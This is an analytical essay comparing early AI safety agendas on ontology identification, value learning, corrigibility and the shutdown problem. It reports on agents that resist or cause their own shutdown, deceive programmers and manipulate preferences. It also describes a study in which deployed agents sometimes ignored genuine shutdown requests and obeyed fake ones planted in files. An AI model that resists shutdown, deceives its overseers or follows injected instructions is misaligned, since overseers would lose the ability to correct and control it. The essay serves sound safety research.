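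*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* repeats the souls example almost word for word, under the heading of goal stability. It cites only Soares's report on world models there, so a reader could credit the example to him. The survey adds the question of whether people can safely state goals in terms of people rather than atoms, or of a classical universe rather than a quantum or simulated one. It also asks whether human history offers any evidence. Almost nobody now values the will of Zeus, presumably because people learned that Zeus doesn't exist, but the compilers doubt that this is much evidence about AI.

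The survey's definition of an ontological crisis does not quite fit its example. Under the definition, a crisis arises when the model behind an agent's preferences turns out not to be "fundamental". A model based on atoms fits this, because atoms exist but consist of smaller things, whereas the AI in the example discovers that souls do not exist at all. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

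Concept generalisation and ontological crises may still lie on one scale. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong puts a car painted a new colour at the easy end, since it is obviously still a car. At the other end are extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what to do. The citation of Tegmark makes sense on this view. But researchers can check a machine's answers against people's at the easy end, and people may have no answers at the far end.

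### Whether a crisis is a third kind of failure

The validity scheme in the 2015 priorities traces a failure to a false assumption φ or a wrong requirement ψ. The souls example fits this scheme. The requirement is to maximise the number of souls in heaven, and the false assumption is that souls exist. If there are none, the number is zero whatever the AI does, so every action satisfies ψ. Russell and his co-authors allow for this combination, in which satisfying ψ does harm because φ is false. As usual, the designers have to give up the assumption and choose another goal, since no translation of the old goal would be correct when the word "soul" refers to nothing.

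The diamond-maker is harder to classify. Its designers were wrong that atoms are fundamental, but diamonds exist, and learning nuclear physics would not change what the designers wanted. So the requirement is not a mistake, and the false assumption should have been harmless. The failure is in the connection between the word "atom" in ψ and the agent's new model. Until the agent finds that connection, it cannot tell whether it has met its requirement. By contrast, when a car slides on ice, "stops within 50 metres" still has a clear meaning, and anyone can measure that the car did not do it.

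It is better to count the connection between symbols and the world as a third condition, because a proof is about symbols, and φ and ψ are claims about the world only if their symbols stand for definite things in it. Stating φ more carefully does not rescue the two-way scheme. If φ assumes only that the world contains things that behave like atoms, it is true under nuclear physics, but the agent still has to work out which things in its model behave like atoms, and this is ontology identification again.

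Validity is still the right heading, because its definition covers any system that meets its formal requirements and behaves badly. But in practice, a researcher with only the two cases in mind would check the assumptions or rewrite the requirement, and neither would help the diamond-maker. Engineers can correct an ordinary false assumption when they notice it, but here the agent may notice the problem first and act on its own reinterpretation before anyone knows that it has one.

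### Learning ψ instead of writing it

Diamond was supposed to be an easy goal to specify, but Soares and Fallenstein think nobody could write out the requirement for goals that matter to people. A machine told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnap people as test subjects. Its makers meant it to cure cancer "without doing anything bad", but understanding that phrase takes a great deal of shared human knowledge.

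It is also not enough for the machine to work out what its makers meant. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Tegmark uses this fact to argue that an AI might come to find its programmed goal banal and look for ways around it. His comparison is doubtful, because people were never trying to spread their genes. As he says himself, they are loyal to their emotional preferences, and they remain so when they use contraceptives. The example supports Soares and Fallenstein's more modest conclusion that a machine must be built to pursue its makers' intentions as well as understand them.

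They therefore propose that the machine learn values from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats in pictures although nobody can write down a rule for what a cat looks like. *Ambiguity identification* is the problem of noticing what the examples leave unspecified. If the training examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things that look happy are good. The machine might build vast numbers of smiling mechanical dolls.

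Soares explains why such a machine would go to extremes. Suppose its goal is to make as many happy-looking figures as possible from 70 tonnes of material. It could make 1,000 figures weighing 70 kilograms each or 70 million weighing a gram each. Its goal doesn't include size or moral worth, so it makes the tiny ones. Soares takes the general point from Russell, who wrote in 2014 that a system optimising only some of the variables will often set the rest to extreme values. The two groups borrowed from each other on this subject.

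A machine that could spot the gaps in its examples could ask its operators about them. But Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy figures need brains, its operators have lost interest. Such a machine would need some idea of which gaps people care about. *Operator modelling* is meant to supply this by having the machine build a model of its operators and extract their preferences from it.

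### Inverse reinforcement learning

Russell had already worked on a way to do this, called inverse reinforcement learning, which he proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000. The machine observes somebody's behaviour and infers what reward they are seeking, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it receives a reward signal and learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

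For example, suppose a commuter regularly walks 30 minutes through a park when the main road would take 20. If she is choosing sensibly, the park route must be worth the extra ten minutes to her. But she may like trees, dislike traffic or want to avoid a shopkeeper she owes money on the main road, and we can't tell which from her walks alone. A machine that wrongly concluded she was walking there for the trees might take her along a tree-lined road full of traffic, so inverse reinforcement learning also needs ambiguity identification.

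Both documents recommend the method cautiously. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that it "may offer a viable approach", and Soares and Fallenstein call it "a good start". Russell and his co-authors list it after a warning that capable agents might manipulate their own reward signals, so they too saw the danger of goals about observations. But only the MIRI papers explain what the method, as it then stood, left unsolved:

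- **Observations and facts.** Existing versions assumed that people seek rewards that depend on what they observe. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. A machine could take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who believes the report will observe a better life in the second case, but would hate it if they knew the truth.
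- **Changing models of people.** A machine might begin by modelling its operator as a simple reward-seeker and later model the same person as cells, atoms and quantum fields. Its way of extracting preferences has to survive each change, so an ontological crisis can happen to its model of the operator too.
- **Influence.** If the machine scores outcomes by the operator's preferences, it may find it easiest to change those preferences. Forbidding all influence is no answer, because every question it asks will influence the operator a little.

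Value learning tries to get ψ right, but it also moves some of the risk into φ. The requirement becomes "do what the operators want", so the designers must assume something about how people's behaviour reflects their wants. The priorities assume a "rational or nearly rational" person, while the survey assumes that the person is a reinforcement learner too. Either assumption could lead a machine to treat a smoker's every cigarette as a considered choice and buy more, even though the smoker is trying to give up.

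Ambiguity identification also appears in MIRI's later agenda on machine learning, where Taylor et al. (2016) list it among their eight topics.

### Where value learning and ontology meet

MIRI's agenda puts ontology identification under reliable agent designs, separate from value learning, even though its first value-learning problem requires multi-level world models that make ontology identification possible. Merging the two headings into validity could have brought this work together, but even the survey discusses ontological crises two subsections after its paragraph on learning values.

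Researchers have disagreed about whether ontology identification and value learning are separate problems. In the discussion of *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, the post's author mostly accepted that a machine able to allow for human mistakes in general would also allow for mistakes caused by people having a different model of the world. On that view, solving value learning would also solve ontology identification. The author still thought ontology identification was worth studying separately, because easier versions of it would help with machines that have concrete tasks and don't need to learn human values.

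Ontology identification might in turn depend on human values. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a puzzle. Suppose a machine could learn to translate between its concepts and ours from a small set of answers to factual questions, and suppose that translating correctly requires an understanding of human values. It is then unclear where the machine got its information about values, since the answers contained none. One commenter replied that it came from the assumption that there is a correct boundary to find. That assumption seems plausible for "diamond", but people may disagree about where the boundary of "happy person" is, and any boundary the machine found would favor some people's views over others'.

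The two groups differ most clearly over goals that the operators cannot state, such as "do what I would want if I knew more and had longer to think". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest that such indirect methods may become more viable as systems become more capable. Soares is more worried by capability. A superintelligent search for persuasive arguments might find some that are both irresistible and wrong, even though arguments that persuade careful people in everyday life are usually good. Asking the operators to judge these arguments would not help, because the arguments would already have persuaded them.

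## Corrigibility under control

A machine that learns human values may learn them wrongly, and someone will then have to switch it off or repair it. In 2014 that was simple, because programmers could stop a program and change its code. Soares and Fallenstein expected it to become much harder with systems that can acquire new hardware, rewrite themselves and build other agents, especially if those systems have reasons to resist. They wanted agents without such reasons, which they called corrigible. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark kept the word and classed the problem as one of control, the category for keeping people in charge of a system that is already running.

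### Reasoning and behaviour

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda treats corrigibility as the question of how an agent would have to reason to take into account that it is unfinished and may be dangerously flawed. Such an agent would accept correction because it recognized that its goals might be mistaken.

The 2015 priorities define a corrigible system as one that doesn't resist people who want to deactivate it, repurpose it or change how it makes decisions, whatever its reasons for not resisting.

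This definition is easier to test, but a system can meet it in ways that give no assurance about more capable systems. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero shuts down whenever people want, because it almost certainly doesn't know that they can shut it down, and it couldn't stop them if it did. A program that did know might behave differently.

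The behavioural definition also requires less of the system than *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) does. That paper says an agent should preferably help its programmers to correct it. The agent must not deceive or manipulate them, it should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too. A system that noticed a broken button and did nothing could still meet the behavioural definition, because it would not be avoiding shutdown.

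Programmers could add rules for these further behaviours, but Soares and colleagues doubt this would work. Suppose a machine has goal U and knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, U\*. It gains if they believe that U and U\* are the same. If they penalise deception, the machine has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that their definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather not build a machine that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if they expected the search to fail.

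However, nobody in 2015 could formalise the agenda's definition. Soares and colleagues admit they were "not even close" to formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed, and they too fall back on a list of required behaviours for a small example. The 2015 priorities therefore left out MIRI's reason for thinking that a list of behaviours would not be enough, rather than a worked-out theory.

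### The shutdown problem

The small example is an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The shutdown problem is to combine them so that the agent meets five conditions:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
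3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

Soares and colleagues chose shutdown because it is the crudest kind of correction and therefore the easiest to study. They did not expect anyone to attach a shutdown button to a real agent.

Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 to it and shutting down is worth 1. The chance that somebody will press its shutdown button is 50%, and the agent can block the button, which lowers its payoff by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it blocks the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it blocks the button.

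Making shutdown more attractive can instead lead the agent to try to get itself shut down. If shutting down had a utility of 20, the agent would expect 15 from leaving the button alone and 19 from giving up 1 to ensure that the button was pressed. An agent that couldn't reach the button might deliberately do something harmful so that its programmers would press it.

The agent should therefore expect the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. Stuart Armstrong had this idea several years earlier, in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines somebody ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have reason to seize the explosives or the person, unless it was indifferent to being destroyed.

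Soares and colleagues use a version of Armstrong's method. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N. If somebody does, it is U_S plus a correction *f*, which depends on the agent's earlier action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*]

E stands for expected value. The correction *f* gives the agent the utility it would have expected if the button had not been pressed, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example, *f* = 10 − 1 = 9.

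| | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Agent with the correction | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The corrected agent leaves the button alone. It also has no reason to give up anything to cause a press, since it expects 10 either way. After a press, its actions can't change the correction, so it still does best by shutting down.

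The programmers can't choose a fixed correction in advance, because they can't foresee how well the agent might do. LessWrong's article *utility indifference* gives this as the reason scaling the two functions by hand fails. Suppose the agent gets lucky and its task becomes worth 30. With a correction of 9, it would expect 20 from leaving the button alone and 29 from blocking it. The correction would have to rise to 29 to remove the incentive to block the button.

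### What indifference leaves out

Soares and colleagues prove that before the button is pressed, the corrected agent acts exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain nobody will press the button. This keeps it from blocking the button but also causes two serious failures.

First, the agent has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey the button would reduce the value of the agent's task from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips this step and somebody presses the button, the machinery will keep running dangerously, which U_S rates at −1,000. The correction is then 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent still expects 10 after a press. It would therefore skip the step however small the loss in value or great the danger. Soares (2017) says in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has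 a Positive Outcome* that such a system would "happily approve" updates that delete the button's code as dead code.

This failure is hard to repair because the fourth and fifth conditions conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser will put no resources into keeping its shutdown button working, and nobody has said how much it should put in. The amount should have a limit, since the agent might otherwise use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

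Second, the agent may use the button to manage the news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after a press, so it expects 10 overall and builds the arm. More generally, it has an incentive to cause its own shutdown after bad luck and to prevent shutdown after good luck.

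Soares and colleagues think that a better theory of counterfactuals might solve the second problem. The agent should consider what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, not what it can infer from the button not being pressed. This makes part of the shutdown problem depend on decision theory, which the 2015 priorities put under validity.

Even a perfect way of combining the two functions would leave open what shutting down means. An agent that has half finished a building might endanger people by stopping every machine at once. If it had to dismantle the building first, parts of the agent would need to keep running for days.

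### The off-switch game

The control section of *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* includes the question of whether great uncertainty could make an agent safe. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, takes up a version of this question. It studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or show the person the plan and let them decide whether to press the off switch.

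Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Carrying it out at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the person always makes the right choice, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The robot would therefore give up almost 4 in expected value to keep its off switch working, whereas an indifferent agent would give up nothing.

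The result depends on how well the person chooses and how unsure the robot is:

- If the person is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 5, and the robot still asks.
- If the person is right only half the time, asking is worth 1, and the robot carries out the plan without asking.
- If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, any chance of a mistaken press makes asking worse than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also warn against making robots as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

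This robot comes close to the agenda's idea of an agent that allows for its own mistakes. But Soares and Fallenstein had already objected that an agent uncertain about its values would still resist changes to how it learns them. Soares and colleagues describe programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can always stop it by saying they are dissatisfied. The machine has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

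In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is the person's utility, and the programmers have told it correctly how a press of the switch relates to that utility. If they have made a mistake in this, the robot may misinterpret the press or be certain that it should ignore it. So the off-switch game provides control only when the hardest part of value learning has already gone well, though people would need the switch most if it had gone badly. The game is still useful, because programmers may get that part right and leave many smaller errors for the person to correct.

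Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. That work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, so the two research programmes were still in contact. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that one earlier version of the game left out how the robot learns human preferences, and treats the person's behaviour as a signal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a shutdown command part of the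 message in which the person reveals their preferences.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tests a simple form of utility indifference in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a person's goals while helping them. Once the machine reaches a state where its shutdown button matters, it gets a reward for shutting down equal to what it expects to get otherwise. It may still do better by avoiding that state or by turning itself into an agent with no button.

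### Agents that want nothing from the button

Thornley asks which features make an agent interfere with its shutdown button. His theorems don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so they cover more agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues do. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the pressed outcome will try to cause one. One condition is that the agent has no preference about tampering itself, apart from its effects. Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough.

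An agent could avoid the problem by not caring how long it runs, but Thornley shows that this is difficult for a useful agent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to the short run with 3. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

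Patience makes this worse, because a more patient agent will sacrifice more to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent would rather find 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow than find 5 today and then shut down, and would rather find 4 today and 8 tomorrow than 5 on each day. Then it prefers 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to stay switched on tomorrow.

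The theorem about the 36 pairs assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that any two options are either ranked or exactly tied. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after either is slightly improved. For example, someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one offers slightly more money. Thornley therefore suggests agents that rank runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths.

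*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The training encouraged agents to choose each possible game length equally often, and to collect as many coins as they could in the length they got. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

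Thorstad objects that this training makes agents give up coins. If a game can last two steps or five, and the longer game has more coins, an ordinary agent will always play the longer game, while an agent trained this way will play it only about half the time. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the longer game. Thorstad describes the loss fairly, but it follows directly from what the designers asked for, because an agent can't take every chance to run for longer and also be neutral about how long it runs.

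Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows what people often take it to show. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The theorem similarly describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong, so an agent that cares about people's preferences may then want to stop. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, and both arguments work only if the agent cares about what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent could often fail to do what people want and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a good argument against treating the theorem as evidence of doom, but it doesn't affect Thornley's main use for the theorems, which is to list conditions that designers can't all satisfy.

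Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a similar conclusion about trained agents. In their model, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad rejects the equal-likelihood assumption because present systems generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that won't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

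*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single reward cannot meet all five conditions of the shutdown problem across a whole class of situations. In these situations the agent can, among other things, replace its future rewards with a larger constant. The result supports the suspicion of Soares and colleagues that solutions might mean abandoning utility maximisation, but it doesn't rule out agents with several separate objectives.

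### Whether the problem belongs under control

Most of the failures described so far are failures of validity under the 2015 priorities' definitions. The plain agent has the requirement ψ that it choose the action with the highest expected utility, and it meets this requirement when it blocks its button. The corrected agent also meets its requirement when it builds an arm to press its button after bad luck. In both cases a verified system does something its makers would hate, as the robot vacuum cleaner does when it dumps out its dirt.

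Corrigibility also differs from the other problems under control because engineers have to solve it before they switch the agent on. They can improve the way a self-driving car returns control to its driver after the car is on the road, but an agent that lacks corrigibility may resist having it added later. Soares and Fallenstein count corrigibility among the problems that people can't delegate to AI. The problem lies in the agent's design rather than in procedures for human operators. Utility indifference, for example, failed because of its formula.

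There is still a good argument for placing corrigibility under control. Most of ψ describes what the system should do, and corrigibility has to work when that part is wrong. A designer who had completely solved validity would have little need for it. The 2015 priorities also distinguish validity from control when they discuss what to do if "the problems of validity and control are not solved". Corrigibility is best understood as validity work done for the sake of control. It is worth doing only if a requirement about accepting correction is easier to get right than a full account of human values. That seems likely, but the difficulty of defining shutdown suggests that even this requirement won't be easy to get right.

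### Domesticity and containment

Domesticity, or having only a small effect on the world, is hard to specify. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its own memory chips are physical, or not to cause big changes when all its actions influence its programmers.

A domestic goal, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe as limited in scope, can still lead to unlimited effort. Soares uses the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which has to fill one cauldron with water. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become slightly surer, by continuing to fetch water in case there is a leak.

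The 2015 priorities also suggest studying agents that care much less about the future than the present, and the survey raises the question of whether this could control an untrusted AI. Thornley's result about patience partly answers this. An impatient agent will give up less to protect itself from a later shutdown, but it will also be less useful. Thornley thinks an agent with no patience would seem to be "flailing wildly".

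Containment, the core of the long-term work under security, is a fallback in case the work on validity and control fails.

### Shutdown as a requirement for current models

Developers now write the requirement in plain language, as in the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

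The ranking specifies how much an agent should give up to stay correctable, which utility indifference left open. Taken literally, it has the problem that Soares and colleagues saw in "at all costs", because a model that always put control first could spend all its time checking that people could still stop it. A language model may interpret a written code more sensibly than a utility maximiser would, but then the safeguard depends on the model's judgement.

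In tests, current models usually stop when told to, but not always. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents at work and gave the agents a tool for checking that a request came from their operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. No model complied in every test, and the highest failure rate for any model on any one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

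Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Others treated a warning about their budget as a reason to hurry. These are versions of the motive both 2015 documents predicted, since a system that stops can't finish its task. But an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and on one set of tasks the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious.

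That suspicion is sometimes justified. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read while working, without giving them the checking tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests and Qwen for none. Judged only by behaviour, Gemini is the more corrigible of the two, but anyone who can edit a file it reads could switch it off. A good requirement therefore has to specify whose requests count, which connects corrigibility to the security category's concern with unauthorised parties. Agents that can check a request may still not comply with it. In the sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

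## What the four categories left out: the reasons for the problems and their order

Corrigibility is the main example Soares and Fallenstein give of research that people can't hand over to machines, because a system with reasons to deceive its makers can hardly be trusted to design its own correction. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark kept the problem but dropped this reason, along with most of MIRI's other arguments, so their readers would not learn why MIRI had picked these problems over others, why it thought theory should come before working systems, or which problems depended on which.

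### Why MIRI chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that met four conditions:

- **Tractable.** The problem is concrete and somebody could make progress on it immediately. This excluded most of the work of aligning an actual smarter-than-human system, since nobody had a working design for one.
- **Uncrowded.** Few people are studying the problem, and ordinary AI research might never solve it.
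- **Focused.** A solution would help people build aligned systems in particular, and not only more intelligent ones.
- **Unsafe to delegate.** People can't leave the problem to the machines they are trying to make safe.

Program verification fails the second condition. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" but leave it out, mainly because a "vibrant community" was already studying it. The 2015 priorities list verification first. The two choices are compatible because MIRI was asking where a few more researchers would make the most difference, while Russell and his co-authors were describing what a whole field should cover.

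The difference matters more for Vingean reflection, which MIRI thought was neglected and the 2015 priorities put under verification. A reader who met it a few pages after the seL4 kernel might assume that experts in program verification were already dealing with it. But the heading also brought the problem to the attention of people with the right skills. Amin's 2026 work on programs that rewrite their own rules shows that computer scientists outside MIRI can work on it, though she may have come to it another way.

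*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* includes traces of MIRI's conditions. Russell and his co-authors say that work on corrigibility "appears tractable and useful", and that "little work" exists on how learned concepts generalise to new contexts. They also say that AI research had mostly produced techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", which resembles MIRI's reason for wanting focused problems. But they don't apply MIRI's conditions to their whole list, and they don't discuss delegation.

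MIRI's own problems meet the focus condition least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein report that some people thought the agenda sounded like general AI theory, and concede that a theory of logical uncertainty or an ideal decision theory could help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They reply that people might build a superintelligence with methods they don't fully understand, but would be unlikely to align it. In its revised agenda, MIRI turns this into the claim that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites "over and above" those of misaligned ones.

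The part about capability has held up well. AI agents now finish research tasks that take people hours, and their builders did not need a theory of logical counterfactuals to make them. The part about alignment is harder to judge because it concerns systems smarter than people, and evidence from current models may not apply to them.

### Theory before application

Soares and Fallenstein defend their interest in theory with an analogy to chess. Set out in steps, the argument is:

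1. Nobody can test a smarter-than-human system in every situation it will meet, and it may find strategies that its makers never imagined. When mistakes could cost lives, good test results and a feeling that the system will keep working are not enough.
2. The makers therefore need to understand why the system should work, and for that they must first know exactly what problem it is meant to solve.
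3. Stating the goal is only part of this. A definition of checkmate doesn't tell anyone how to find a good move, whereas the idea of a search tree does.
4. An ideal method is useful even if no computer can run it, because it shows what practical shortcuts are trying to approximate.
5. People now understand general intelligence about as well as they understood mechanical chess before anyone had thought of search trees.
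6. Theory doesn't always arrive in time, because engineers sometimes build things before anyone understands them.
7. Researchers should therefore work out the theory of dangerous systems before anyone builds them.

A search tree contains every possible move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of the game. The player works backwards from the endings. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, one that lets the player win and one that makes the player lose, while move B always leads to a draw. The opponent will answer A with the reply that makes the player lose, so B is the better move. No computer can do this for a whole game of chess, so a practical program looks some way ahead and estimates the value of the positions where it stops. Its programmers can still ask how good the estimates are, because they know that each one is an estimate of the value the full tree would give.

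To show that it was not always obvious that a machine could play chess, Soares and Fallenstein cite Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board, so only a thinking being could play. He missed that a machine can choose its moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, as Claude Shannon described in 1950.

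When MIRI released the agenda, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed. The reader thought the two had to develop together and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but replied that nobody had a generally intelligent one and that waiting would be imprudent. Another objection was that engineers knew the physical laws behind bridges and aircraft but still needed experiments, because materials and airflow were too complicated to work out from the laws alone. Soares accepted that practical work was necessary both before and after the theory.

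After these concessions, the claim is that some confusions about intelligence need conceptual work and that more experiments won't clear them up. This is more plausible than the original argument's conclusion, and MIRI's later wording is closer to it. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that in safety-critical applications it was crucial "that the theory come first". In the revision, this became "certain theoretical insights come first".

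A deeper objection to step 5, also raised at the time, is that general intelligence may not approximate any ideal. The human brain, the only example then available, seems to be a large collection of learned shortcuts that keeps changing. Soares replied by asking what the shortcuts were for. He argued that anyone who could describe a method that worked with limited computing power should be able to describe one that worked with unlimited power, which is an easier problem, and he had not seen such a description.

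That is a fair challenge, but the analogy still assumes too much. A full search tree settles which move is best only because chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. There is no agreed definition of success for an agent that acts freely in the world. Logical induction is the best evidence on MIRI's side, since theorists found an exact criterion for one kind of reasoning without a prototype to study. But it has not yet done for reasoning what the search tree did for chess, because its discoverers left the question of whether a practical version would work to experiment.

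Russell, Dewey and Tegmark do not use the chess argument, and ask for theory and experiment together. They want secure test-beds for AI systems "at a variety of capability levels" and experiments on simple systems that acquire resources or resist change. This resembles the view of MIRI's first critic, and it now seems the better approach to a problem such as shutdown, where experimenters have real models to test. It helps less with decision theory, because without the chess argument a reader has little reason to think that anyone should settle what a good decision is before building a machine that makes decisions.

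### Which problem comes first

MIRI's problems also came in a rough order, in which a theory of logical uncertainty was a prerequisite for both naturalized induction and counterfactuals.

The table shows the main other links between parts of the agenda, and a link to utility indifference that MIRI's researchers suggested in their paper on corrigibility.

| Problem | Problem it draws on | Places in the 2015 priorities |
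|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | Logical uncertainty | Both under validity |
| Counterfactuals | Logical uncertainty | Both under validity |
| Vingean reflection | Logical uncertainty | Verification; validity |
| Learning values from examples | Ontology identification | Validity; absent except through a citation |
| Utility indifference | Counterfactuals | Control; validity |

Only the first two links stay within one category. A researcher who read only the passage on control would not learn that decision theory might help with the shutdown button, and one who read only the passage on verification would not learn that trust in a successor might depend on logical uncertainty. Russell and his co-authors do call the foundational topics "deeply linked", but they apply the phrase only to the topics in the same paragraph, and Vingean reflection is not one of them.

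Soares and Fallenstein treat Vingean reflection as a separate problem, although an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. They single it out because people make mistakes and this is the case where a mistake would matter most. They admit that it may seem premature to study it before there is a general theory of logical uncertainty, but argue that work on this hard case can show what the general theory has to achieve.

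The history so far supports a loose version of this order. Logical induction, the main advance on logical uncertainty, produced reasoners that mostly trust their own future beliefs, which bears on Vingean reflection, but it helped much less with counterfactuals. Researchers had already made progress on cooperation between programs that read each other's code, using formal proofs and no theory of logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty was therefore not the bottleneck for decision theory that the agenda might suggest, and a vague phrase like "deeply linked" has proved more accurate than a strict order would have. Still, a funder with money for only one project would have learned more from MIRI's version.

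### How likely the danger is

Soares and Fallenstein start from the premise that most goals would by default set a superintelligent agent against people. Russell and his co-authors only report the argument for this. They justify long-term research by citing the "non-negligible" chance of success in AI and comparing the research to home insurance.

The premise in the 2015 priorities is about the chance that researchers will build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, while MIRI's is about how such a system would behave by default, if its builders took no special care. A reader needs both to estimate the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is built. If the chance that it would then turn against people is 90%, the overall risk is 9%, but if that second chance is 1%, the overall risk is 0.1%.

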